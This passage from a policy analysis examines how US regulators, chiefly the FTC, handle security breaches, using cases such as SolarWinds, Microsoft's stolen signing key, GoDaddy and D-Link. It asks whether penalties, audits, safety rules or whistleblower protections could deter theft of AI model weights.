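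In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He rejected the claim that the company's first reports of the attack had misled investors, finding that the claim relied on hindsight. He also held that a law on accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity controls. But he let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the suit without any payment from SolarWinds, and said that doing so did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

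The surviving claim is the SEC argument closest to an FTC deception case. If a company misdescribes its password practices, the description is false even if the later intruder is the SVR, so the company can't use the attacker's skill as a defense. However, the SEC never had to prove the claim at trial.

### Microsoft: a stolen key that nobody missed

In May 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on Microsoft's servers. It had obtained a signing key, a secret string of data that Microsoft used to produce login tokens, which let it forge tokens for other people's accounts. The group read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

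The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after it began. The department had paid for detailed logs, which Microsoft sold as an extra at the time, and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. It told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft announced the intrusion on 11 July and said the hackers were based in China.

The theft of the key resembles a theft of weights more closely than the database thefts do. Copying the key left the original in place, and Microsoft noticed nothing until the thieves used their copy. It then could not establish how or when they had obtained it. Microsoft first suggested that they might have found the key in data saved after a software crash, but later admitted that it had no evidence of this. The thieves were caught because they had to use the key on Microsoft's own servers, where customers could see the results, whereas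 a government that steals weights can run the model on its own machines.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage, and it had no alert for keys too old to be in use. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The board could investigate and make recommendations, but it could not fine anyone. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

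Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate in July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public. He pointed out that Microsoft had been under a 20-year FTC order over its login service until December 2022, and asked whether the company had violated that order through its mistakes with the key while the order was still in force. If it had, the FTC could have sought penalties without a further warning. Wyden wrote to the agency again in September 2025 about Microsoft's role in a ransomware attack on the hospital company Ascension.

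The FTC does not appear to have brought a security case in response to either letter. In late 2024 it opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that reportedly covered its security products among others, but that investigation concerns competition. The agency may have looked into the key privately and closed the matter, as it does with most investigations. A known breach, an official finding of avoidable errors and a senator's request were together not enough to produce a public case.

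### What naming the attacker does in law

In a Section 5 case, the FTC has to prove something about the company, such as a false promise or an unfair practice. It does not have to prove who the thief was. Equifax settled before prosecutors had publicly named its attackers. Officials had named Marriott's attackers but still had not charged them when the company settled six years later.

Attribution matters much more to other parts of the government. Prosecutors need names for an indictment, and to convict someone of economic espionage they must show that the person intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Treasury needs a target for sanctions. These measures rarely put the hackers in prison, because their governments don't hand them over. Victims can seldom sue a foreign government for hacking them from abroad, because American courts have held that it is immune.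 That often leaves the breached company as the only party a regulator or consumer can take action against.

The attacker's identity can still affect an unfairness case, because it changes the likely injury. Someone who sells Social Security numbers will probably cause fraud, whereas an intelligence service may keep them to identify foreign spies. Marriott's guests might reasonably have worried less about their bank accounts after hearing that China had their passport numbers. Theft of model weights could be the reverse, because a hostile state that can use a model to attack hospitals or power companies is a greater danger to consumers than a hobbyist who wants a free chatbot. Proof that such a state had the weights would help the FTC show that injury was likely, but it may be classified.

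### The state-attacker defence

Blaming a state helps a company legally mainly by supporting a defence. FTC cases depend on whether security was reasonable, and DFRLab found the word "reasonable" in all 44 of the complaints it analysed for security failures. A company can argue that reasonable security keeps out ordinary criminals, and that no private business can be expected to defeat a foreign military. It can then argue that its lapses made no difference, because the attackers would have found another way in.

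The facts of these intrusions weaken much of that argument. Chinese officers got into Equifax through a flaw that the government had warned about two months or so earlier. The FTC alleged similar failures at Marriott, and Microsoft had left a seven-year-old key in service. State hackers have no reason to use an expensive zero-day on a poorly secured company, so a state's involvement is little evidence of how hard the break-in was. GAO also reports that the people who found Equifax's flaw in March got into the site and ran commands, which Equifax described as a separate incident from the theft in May. Anyone who scanned for the flaw could have done the same.

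The FTC can also cite the 2015 Wyndham case, in which the appeals court held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even though a criminal hacker was the more direct cause. After the Equifax settlement, the FTC wrote of "reasonably foreseeable (and preventable) threats" in its advice to businesses. AI developers can hardly call state theft unforeseeable, because they discuss it in their own safety reports. It is much harder to establish whether they could have prevented it.

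SolarWinds had the best case of the five for this defence. The SVR wrote custom malware, tested it for months and hid it inside a genuine update, and few companies of that size would have caught it. The defence would be stronger for a developer that had installed its updates, restricted access to the weights and watched its outgoing traffic, but still lost the weights to a chain of zero-days. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer is secure against such an attacker. The review board was able to criticise Microsoft by comparing it with better-run competitors, but a developer accused of failing to stop a state could point out that its competitors would have failed too.

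Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known negligence case, the owner of two tugboats had not equipped them with working radios, and they sailed into a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held this owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The FTC could make a similar argument about AI developers, though it would have to show that the precaution was worth its cost.

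The Wyndham court said that test weighs the probability and size of the expected harm against the cost of stronger security. For example, protection that costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a state theft from 10% to 5% would be worth buying if a theft were expected to cause consumers more than $4 billion of harm. These numbers are invented, and the FTC would struggle to replace them with real ones. Nobody knows how often states steal weights, and the harm from a stolen model could range from negligible to catastrophic.

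The defence also requires the company to know how the attackers got in. Equifax could not claim that they had used an exotic method, because its logs showed otherwise. A developer whose logs had expired might say that only a state could have broken in, and the FTC would struggle to prove that the intruder had guessed a password.

### Distillation leaves records

The US government has shown that it can name foreign companies for taking value from American AI models when it has good evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, or training on American models' outputs. The agencies made the accusation on 8 September 2026, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale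 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies say the six Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

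A firm that distils a model has to keep sending requests to the developer's servers through accounts. Anthropic had already counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges that it attributed to three of the firms, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. The agencies advise developers to look for similar traces, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also report that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Such an attempt would be visible in the text of the requests.

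Even with all these records, the agencies seem to have made mistakes. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it shows that the details of an attribution can be unreliable even when the evidence is plentiful.

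OpenAI and Anthropic were also willing to complain publicly about distillation in early 2026, before the White House made its own accusation in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Distillation makes a developer look like the victim of someone who abused a service it sells. A theft of weights would suggest that the developer had failed to guard its most valuable property, and might leave it with no account records to use as evidence.

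### Five intrusions that somebody found

These five cases are a favourable sample for breach-triggered enforcement because someone eventually discovered all of them, and they are also unusually famous. The BRICKSTORM hackers got into dozens of organisations, but the public doesn't know most of the victims' names and so cannot check how regulators responded. In the two cases the FTC brought, millions of people had lost personal information. None of the five shows how the agency would treat a company that had lost only its own secrets.

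| Company | Entry | Time undetected and who noticed | Public learned | Attacker named | Regulators' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | May 2017 | About 76 days; its own administrator | September 2017 | China, by indictment in February 2020 | At least $575 million to settle with the FTC, CFPB and states in July 2019 |
| Starwood (Marriott) | July 2014 | About four years; an internal alert | November 2018 | China, by the secretary of state in December 2018; no charges announced | FTC order in December 2024, without a penalty; $52 million to states; £18.4 million fine in Britain |
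| Yahoo | 2014 | Possibly most of a year, but only days after the main theft; its own security team | September 2016 | Russia, by indictment in March 2017 | $35 million SEC penalty in April 2018 for misleading investors; no FTC case announced |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | Nearly two years; FireEye, a customer | December 2020 | Russia, by the White House in April 2021 | SEC sued in October 2023 and dropped the case in November 2025; no FTC case announced |
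| Microsoft | May 2023 for the email; unknown for the key | About a month for the email; the State Department, a customer | July 2023 | A group based in China, by Microsoft in July 2023 | Review board found it preventable in 2024; no FTC security case announced |

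## How undetected theft weakens deterrence

Regulators penalise one company partly so that others will take more care. The standard theory of how this works comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. They consider both how heavy the punishment would be and how likely they are to receive it. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as well as a certain fine of $100.

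An AI developer whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime, and its own possible offence is poor security. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives a version of the theory that fits this better. A firm chooses how much to spend on care by minimising the sum of that spending and the payments it expects to make for accidents. For weight theft, the developer would minimise:

spending on security + (chance of a theft × chance of paying × penalty)

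The chance of paying a penalty is the product of three probabilities: that somebody notices the theft, that somebody who knows about it then discloses it, and that the FTC then investigates and obtains a penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 30%, 50% and 30%. Multiplied together, they give 4.5%, so a $500 million fine becomes an expected penalty of only $22.5 million per theft. If the chance of a theft is 10% a year, the expected penalty is $2.25 million a year. A developer that cared only about the FTC would spend no more than $2.25 million a year to avoid the penalty.

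The true chances could be much higher or lower, but the FTC alone cannot raise the chance of paying above the chance that it hears about a theft. On these figures, penalising every theft it heard about would raise the chance of paying only to 15%. The $500 million is also a high estimate, because a first offender normally pays no civil penalty and mainly faces legal bills and the cost of complying with an order.

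A developer that has staked its future on building the most capable model first may also like taking risks. Becker discusses a common view among judges that a higher chance of conviction deters crime more than a harsher sentence does, and in his theory this is true of offenders who like risk. If the developer is one of them, a 4.5% chance of a large penalty would deter it less than a guaranteed penalty 4.5% as large.

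### What a developer loses anyway

Developers have their own reasons to protect their weights, because they spend heavily on training a model and want to keep their lead over competitors. This motive doesn't depend on anyone discovering the theft. If a foreign company used stolen weights to win customers, the developer would lose sales even if it never learned why.

But the developer bears only part of the harm. In the earlier invented example, protection costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. Suppose a theft would cost the developer's business $1 billion and do $4 billion of harm to outsiders, such as hospitals and banks that the thief attacks with the model.

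| Loss | Expected amount per theft | Yearly saving from better security |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own business | $1 billion | $50 million |
| FTC penalty | $22.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Harm to outsiders | $4 billion | $200 million |

Better security would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. But the developer would save only about $51 million, which is less than the cost, so it would have no financial reason to buy the security. Nearly all of that saving comes from protecting its own business, so the FTC penalty barely affects the decision.

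The developer could bear an even smaller share of the harm if the attacker is a state, because an intelligence service might use the model against other countries' power companies without competing for the developer's customers.

Investors may punish a company more heavily than the FTC does. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites 2004 research by Cavusoglu and colleagues, which found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. If Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, lost the same percentage, its value would fall by about $31 billion, more than 60 times the $500 million penalty. An average from 2004 is a poor guide to one of the world's most valuable companies, but even a much smaller fall would exceed the penalty.

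However, investors react to the announcement of a theft, not the theft. The prospect of losing $31 billion gives a developer a strong reason both to prevent thefts and to keep quiet about any that occur.

Customers are a weaker check on developers. Shavell notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which rewards safer firms. But few of a developer's customers can judge how well it guards its weights, and those who can may not care, because a thief can take the weights without touching their data. The thief may also use the weights to attack someone who was never a customer, such as a hospital.

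### Multiplying the penalty

When offenders often escape, a regulator can compensate by imposing larger penalties on those it catches. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula divides the harm by the chance of liability. If that chance is 4.5% and the theft did $500 million of harm, the penalty would be $11.1 billion, about 22 times the harm. The developer's expected payment would then equal the harm again.

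The FTC can't do this for a first offence, because there is normally no penalty to multiply. If a company had broken an earlier order, the FTC could seek $53,088 per violation, but it would need about 209,000 violations to reach $11.1 billion. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for breaking an earlier FTC order, was less than half that amount.

If Congress gave the FTC the power to multiply penalties, the agency would still have to know the chance of liability. If people noticed only 3% of thefts instead of 30%, the right multiple would rise to 222, and nobody can count unnoticed thefts. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) also shows that dividing the harm by the chance of punishment often fails to produce the best level of deterrence. The right penalty may be lower or higher, depending on how the legal system sets penalties.

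A very large penalty could also lead developers to disclose fewer thefts. Suppose the FTC raised the penalty from $500 million to $5 billion, and developers responded by disclosing 5% of the thefts they noticed instead of 50%. The expected penalty would still be $22.5 million, but the government would hear about only a tenth as many thefts.

Shavell warns that damages that exceed the harm can push firms to spend too much on care if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was. An AI developer might buy whatever protections would look best to an investigator. According to Polinsky and Shavell, punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible.

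### The incentive not to look

If the FTC can penalise only the thefts that come to light, a developer that improves its detection raises its own expected penalty. Suppose it buys monitoring that doubles its chance of noticing a theft, from 30% to 60%. Its expected penalty for each theft also doubles, from $22.5 million to $45 million.

This disincentive to investigate matters little while a theft is in progress. A developer that catches an intruder halfway through a three-month upload can cut the connection before the thief has a complete model, and preventing that loss is worth far more than $22.5 million. The disincentive matters much more when a theft may have finished last year. Searching old logs can't bring the weights back, and it may turn up something the developer has to tell investors. The search can still show how the intruder got in, which would help protect the next model, but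 a cautious lawyer might see it mostly as a risk.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately avoided looking. Anthropic searched 133 million old exchanges after its monitoring failed, and published what it found. But companies in other industries have avoided creating evidence that could be used against them. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed people who handle breaches and found that this can begin before any intrusion. Some lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that the same secrecy keeps insurers from learning which security measures work.

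One remedy is to reduce the legal risk of writing down findings. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* proposes that Congress create a new legal privilege to encourage thorough investigations after a breach. Companies would then have less reason to avoid investigating, but if the privilege also applied against the FTC, the agency would lose some of its best evidence.

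### GoDaddy: poor monitoring as a violation

The FTC can also give companies a reason to look for breaches by treating poor monitoring as a violation in itself. It did this with GoDaddy, a web-hosting company with about five million customers. In its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc*, the FTC alleged that the company had been "blind to vulnerabilities and threats" in the systems where it hosted customers' websites.

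GoDaddy's policy was to keep logs for at least a year, but in some cases it kept them for seven days or not at all. Until 2020, employees reviewed the logs of one major service only occasionally and by hand. As of September 2020, the company's main tool for tracking its equipment covered about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices the company eventually identified.

An intruder got into GoDaddy's hosting systems in October 2019 and stayed for six months without setting off an alert. In March 2020 an intruder, possibly a different one, caused an outage of the company's front page. GoDaddy then hired a security firm, which found that somebody had been collecting customers' and employees' login details. GoDaddy never learned how the first intruder had entered because its logs were poor. It learned of two more intrusions, in 2021 and 2022, from customers' questions.

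The FTC charged GoDaddy with unfairness for its poor security, including failures to log and monitor. It also charged the company with deception because GoDaddy had advertised that its security team monitored customers' sites "around the clock".

The FTC didn't need to know how the intruder had entered GoDaddy's network, so missing logs may not protect an AI developer. If a developer keeps poor logs and somebody else discovers a theft, its ignorance becomes part of the FTC's case against it.

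But GoDaddy's intrusions, like the one at Illuminate, were discovered only because something visibly went wrong. Many of the injuries the FTC alleged also fell on GoDaddy's own customers and visitors to those customers' websites, which made the unfairness claim easier to bring. The final order requires a security programme and outside assessments, but the terms the FTC announced include no payment.

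Poor monitoring could still save a developer money, even if the developer expected a tough response. Suppose poor monitoring cuts the chance that anyone notices a theft from 30% to 10%, but the missing logs raise the FTC's chance of winning a penalty for a detected theft from 30% to 90%. The developer's chance of paying a penalty after a theft is 9% either way, and it has saved the cost of the monitoring.

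### Adding audits

Laube and Böhme studied changing this calculation by requiring companies to report breaches to an authority, auditing some of the companies that report nothing, and fining those with an unreported breach. In their mathematical model, two companies each choose how much to spend on security, and a breach at one makes a breach at the other more likely. If one company reports a breach, the authority can use that information to help the other.

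Reporting is costly for the company, because of paperwork and possible damage to its reputation. Call this the disclosure cost. A company that reports pays it for certain. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless an audit finds the breach, in which case it pays both the disclosure cost and a fine. It will therefore report only if:

chance of an audit ≥ disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + fine)

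Without audits, no fine is large enough to make a company report, because the company never expects to pay it. If disclosing a theft would cost a developer $1 billion, the formula gives these minimum chances:

| Fine for an unreported theft | Minimum chance of an audit |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.9% |
| $500 million | 67% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $9 billion | 10% |

If disclosure would cost Anthropic $31 billion, even a $500 million fine would require a 98% chance of an audit.

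Laube and Böhme use Germany to show how demanding this would be across a whole economy. The country had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so a 50% chance of an audit would mean more than 40,000 audits. This is much less of a problem for frontier AI, because only a small number of companies have weights that a foreign government would prioritize stealing, and a regulator could audit all of them.

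The greater difficulty is the model's assumption that an audit finds every breach. If an audit found only 30% of state thefts, a developer facing a $1 billion disclosure cost and a $1 billion fine would stay silent even if it were certain to be audited. Reporting would cost it $1 billion, while silence would cost an expected $600 million, which is 30% of the combined disclosure cost and fine. The fine would have to exceed about $2.3 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice.

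Audits also cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the same fine. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches, a figure based on a 1999 test of intrusion-detection software. If developers missed 70% of state thefts and a regulator gave half of the developers a perfect audit, 35% of those that had lost their weights would pay a fine for a theft they knew nothing about. Some would deserve the fine for neglecting their monitoring, but others would have faced an attacker that no developer could have detected.

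The threat of such a fine gives companies a reason to look for thefts. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), finds that a reporting duty can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, depending on how the authority enforces it. Punishing only known thefts therefore creates the incentive not to look, and audits with penalties for missed thefts can reverse it. For model weights, extra spending on detection would hardly be a problem in itself, but developers also have to prevent theft.

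Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting works best when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure is cheap, companies detect most breaches and the authority receiving the reports gives useful advice. Weight theft meets some of these conditions. The same state attackers probably target several developers, so a warning from one could help the others. But disclosure is expensive and detection is unreliable. Laube and Böhme doubt that regulators can easily set fines at a level where reporting laws do more good than harm.

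### Liability after harm or rules before it

If penalties after a theft deter so little, a regulator could set security rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Breach-triggered enforcement isn't quite liability in Shavell's sense, because the FTC brings the case and victims may receive nothing, but like liability it begins after something has gone wrong.

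Liability has an advantage where companies understand their risks better than the government does. A developer knows its own network, and how a new control would affect its researchers' work, far better than an FTC lawyer does. But intelligence agencies may know more about which foreign hackers are targeting the developer and how. The people a stolen model might harm know least of all. Shavell notes in a later article that liability makes use of what victims know about how they were harmed, and that regulation may be better when only the state can find out. The case for liability based on knowledge is therefore mixed, though a rule written by the FTC alone would probably miss a lot.

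Liability can work for moderate harm, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe because developers cannot pay for damage that exceeds their assets. The largest developers could pay a substantial penalty, since even $11.1 billion would be less than 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. But a smaller developer with $10 billion in assets could not pay for a $100 billion attack, so under liability it would treat the attack as a $10 billion problem. A stolen model that helped someone disable a power grid might do more damage than even a large developer could cover.

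The clearest argument for rules is that a developer may escape a lawsuit. In the example, the developer escapes a penalty for more than 95% of thefts. Lawsuits by victims of a later attack would hardly make up for this, because the victims would struggle to identify the model.

Liability normally costs less to run than regulation, because courts and agencies act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that may never have a problem. Even so, Shavell cites estimates that delivering each dollar to victims through liability costs a dollar or more. Regulation would also cost less than usual here because there are few companies to check. If inspecting ten leading developers cost $5 million each per year, the total would be $50 million a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one $4 billion theft every 80 years. The developers' own compliance costs, including slower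 research, could be much larger.

A developer whose weights are stolen is so likely to escape liability that relying on liability alone makes little sense, but that isn't a reason for the FTC to abandon it. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape liability. A rule could require a developer to keep its logs and limit uploads from the machines that hold the weights. The threat of an FTC case would then give the developer some reason to fix a weakness that regulators hadn't anticipated.

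## Building a case when no theft is known

An FTC case can push a developer to protect its weights before a theft only if the agency can bring the case without a breach. The FTC has brought such cases since it began its security work. According to DFRLab, its earliest security cases were all deception cases, which don't require a breach.

### Broken promises without a breach

In July 2001 a coalition of consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the FTC about Passport, a Microsoft service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. A companion service, Passport Wallet, stored their card numbers. The FTC investigated and in August 2002 accused Microsoft of overstating Passport's security. It also alleged that Microsoft had falsely described Wallet purchases as safer than ordinary purchases on the same sites, and had kept a sign-in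 history that its privacy policy didn't mention.

The FTC found no breach at Microsoft, only the possibility of one, according to NextTV's *Microsoft settles with FTC*. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." EPIC alleged that Microsoft had suffered further breaches after the complaint, Galexia notes, but the FTC didn't rely on them.

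The Passport case took 13 months from complaint to settlement, compared with almost four and a half years from breach to final order for Illuminate. The Passport order required Microsoft to run a security programme and have an outside professional certify it every two years. In 2023, Senator Wyden asked whether Microsoft's mistakes with its stolen signing key had violated that order. The order might have let the FTC seek penalties over a state intrusion, although it came from a complaint two decades earlier about a service with no known breach.

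The ticket seller Fandango and the credit-score service Credit Karma both promised that their phone apps handled personal details securely. According to the FTC (2014), both had switched off a standard check that the app was connected to the company's real server. An attacker on public wifi could have intercepted card numbers from Fandango's customers and Social Security numbers from Credit Karma's, and the FTC did not have to show that anyone had.

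Fandango's app had an SSL flaw for almost four years. A security researcher reported it, but the company's customer-service software misclassified the report as a password-reset request and replied with reset instructions. A user warned Credit Karma about the same flaw in its iPhone app, and a month later the company released an Android app that also had it. Threatpost's *FTC Settles With Fandango, Credit Karma Over SSL Issues in Mobile Apps* reports that neither company paid a penalty, but both accepted outside assessments every other year for 20 years.

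Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold office software to dentists and advertised that it encrypted patients' records to an industry standard. The FTC alleged that the company knew it was using a weaker method. According to *Henry Schein settles FTC charges it misled customers about encryption* (2016), a researcher had spotted the weakness and explained it to the blogger Dissent, who complained to the FTC. The researcher then sent the agency a technical supplement.

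Schein agreed to pay $250,000 and to tell its customers the truth about the software. It admitted no wrongdoing and described the case as a disagreement over the word "encrypted". WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Software Provider over Encryption Claims* calls the payment the first in a case over marketing claims about data security. The blogger Dissent was surprised that the FTC had acted, and wished the agency had the resources to act on the blog's other complaints.

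Tapplock, a Canadian company, sold "unbreakable" padlocks that opened with a fingerprint or a phone. In June 2018 three independent researchers publicly reported serious flaws in them, according to ZwillGen's *Not So Safe and Secure* (2020). Researchers could open a lock by unscrewing its back panel, get into customers' accounts, and see where their locks were. The FTC alleged that Tapplock had never tested whether its locks were secure. The company settled in 2020, though it had no known breach.

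All of these companies had made specific promises, and in the later cases outsiders could check them by testing the product, for example by downloading the Credit Karma app or trying to open a padlock with a screwdriver. An AI developer's customers see only the model's answers, which are the same however well the weights are protected. To bring a similar case over weights, the FTC would need information from an employee, someone who had broken in, or the developer's own documents.

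### D-Link: no victim, no unfairness claim

If a developer has promised little, the FTC has to argue that its security is unfair, which is much harder without a victim. In January 2017 the agency sued D-Link, a maker of home routers and internet-connected cameras. It alleged that the devices had well-known flaws, such as built-in passwords that owners could not change, and that D-Link had failed to protect the private key used to validate software updates. D-Link had advertised "the best possible encryption".

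Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness claim that September in his *Order re Motion to Dismiss*. The FTC had not identified anyone who had lost money or whose data or camera an intruder had reached. Donato wrote that its allegations amounted to "a mere possibility of injury at best". He found the lack of identified victims striking because the flaws dated from 2011 and the FTC said it had investigated thoroughly. He contrasted the case with Wyndham, where the FTC had alleged more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

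Donato rejected D-Link's broader objections. He held that Section 5 covers data security even though the statute doesn't mention it, and that the FTC need not write detailed rules before suing. He also suggested repairing the unfairness claim with an argument the FTC had not made. He wrote that buying a device that was not reasonably secure would probably come close to a substantial injury, especially when many customers had each lost a little.

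Three of the five deception claims survived. Donato required the FTC to specify what D-Link had said, when it said it and why it was false. He dismissed claims based mostly on undated material, and one based on a camera brochure that had the word "SECURITY" in a corner but made no promise about hackers. Anyone who wants the FTC to act on an AI developer's public statements should therefore save dated copies of those statements.

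The case later settled with no finding of liability, according to *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*, a statement from Cause of Action Institute, which defended the company. D-Link agreed in 2019 to run a software-security programme and accept outside assessments for ten years.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *4 Takeaways from FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017) concludes that the FTC will struggle to show substantial injury without evidence that someone has misused data. That may be too strong, because D-Link was one trial judge's ruling on one complaint and doesn't bind other courts. But the conclusion fits Judge Chappell's decision in LabMD, which also depended on the difference between possible and likely harm.

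An unfairness case over weights that nobody is known to have stolen would have the same weakness as the D-Link case, because there would be no known victim. Years without one are fairly good evidence that a router's flaws do little harm, since people often notice fraud. They are much weaker evidence that poorly secured weights are safe, because a state theft may leave no sign. To persuade a judge of this, the FTC would need concrete facts, such as an internal test in which the developer's own staff reached the weights, or government evidence that foreign hackers had tried to reach them.

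Donato's suggestion about overpriced products might not help much either. People who buy a router are paying partly for a secure home network, but chatbot customers probably aren't paying for the developer to keep its weights from a foreign government, unless the developer used that as a selling point.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

A developer's employees know the most about its weaknesses. Leopold Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he wrote a memo in 2023, while working at OpenAI, because he thought the company's protection of its weights and research secrets from foreign spies was "egregiously insufficient". By his account, he showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later.

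Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leadership was unhappy he had gone to the board, that human resources gave him a formal warning, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

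OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure and said it had dealt with the incident and reported it to the board before he joined. But in his account, the incident happened after he had written the memo as an employee, so the two sides may have been talking about different incidents.

An outsider can't settle this dispute, but the FTC could learn much more by demanding the memo, the board's minutes and the personnel file. If the memo was accurate, it would have been better evidence of weak security than anything OpenAI had published. But Aschenbrenner sent it to the board, not to a regulator, and it became public only after he had lost his job.

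### What the law would protect now

California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority (which would include the FTC), a superior, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The law was still in force in November 2026, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), although a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

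A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give each employee who reports a monthly update on its response, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An employee could now use this process to get a memo like Aschenbrenner's to OpenAI's board anonymously.

But the danger has to come from a "catastrophic risk", which has the same high threshold of deaths or damage as in SB 53's rules on incident reports. Suppose an engineer fears that a foreign government will steal the weights and that its hackers will direct the model against hospitals. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that an attack directed by humans doesn't count, however large it is.

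Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict that much damage. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But an employee may not want to risk a career on a dispute over how many deaths to expect.

Reporting a broken promise is much easier, because a large developer that departs from its published safety framework violates SB 53. If the framework requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and an engineer sees a manager routinely approve it alone, the engineer can report a violation without predicting any deaths. LawAI concludes that California's general whistleblower law protects every employee who reports such a violation, including those outside the safety and security teams.

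SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. Early drafts did, and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version by arguing that protecting too many people might unfairly expose companies' trade secrets. That concern is real for leaks to reporters but weaker for reports to the government, because SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests. A 2016 federal law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

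An employee who sues over retaliation under SB 53 has a fairly good chance in court, because once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". SB 53 also doesn't address a company's power to take back an employee's shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

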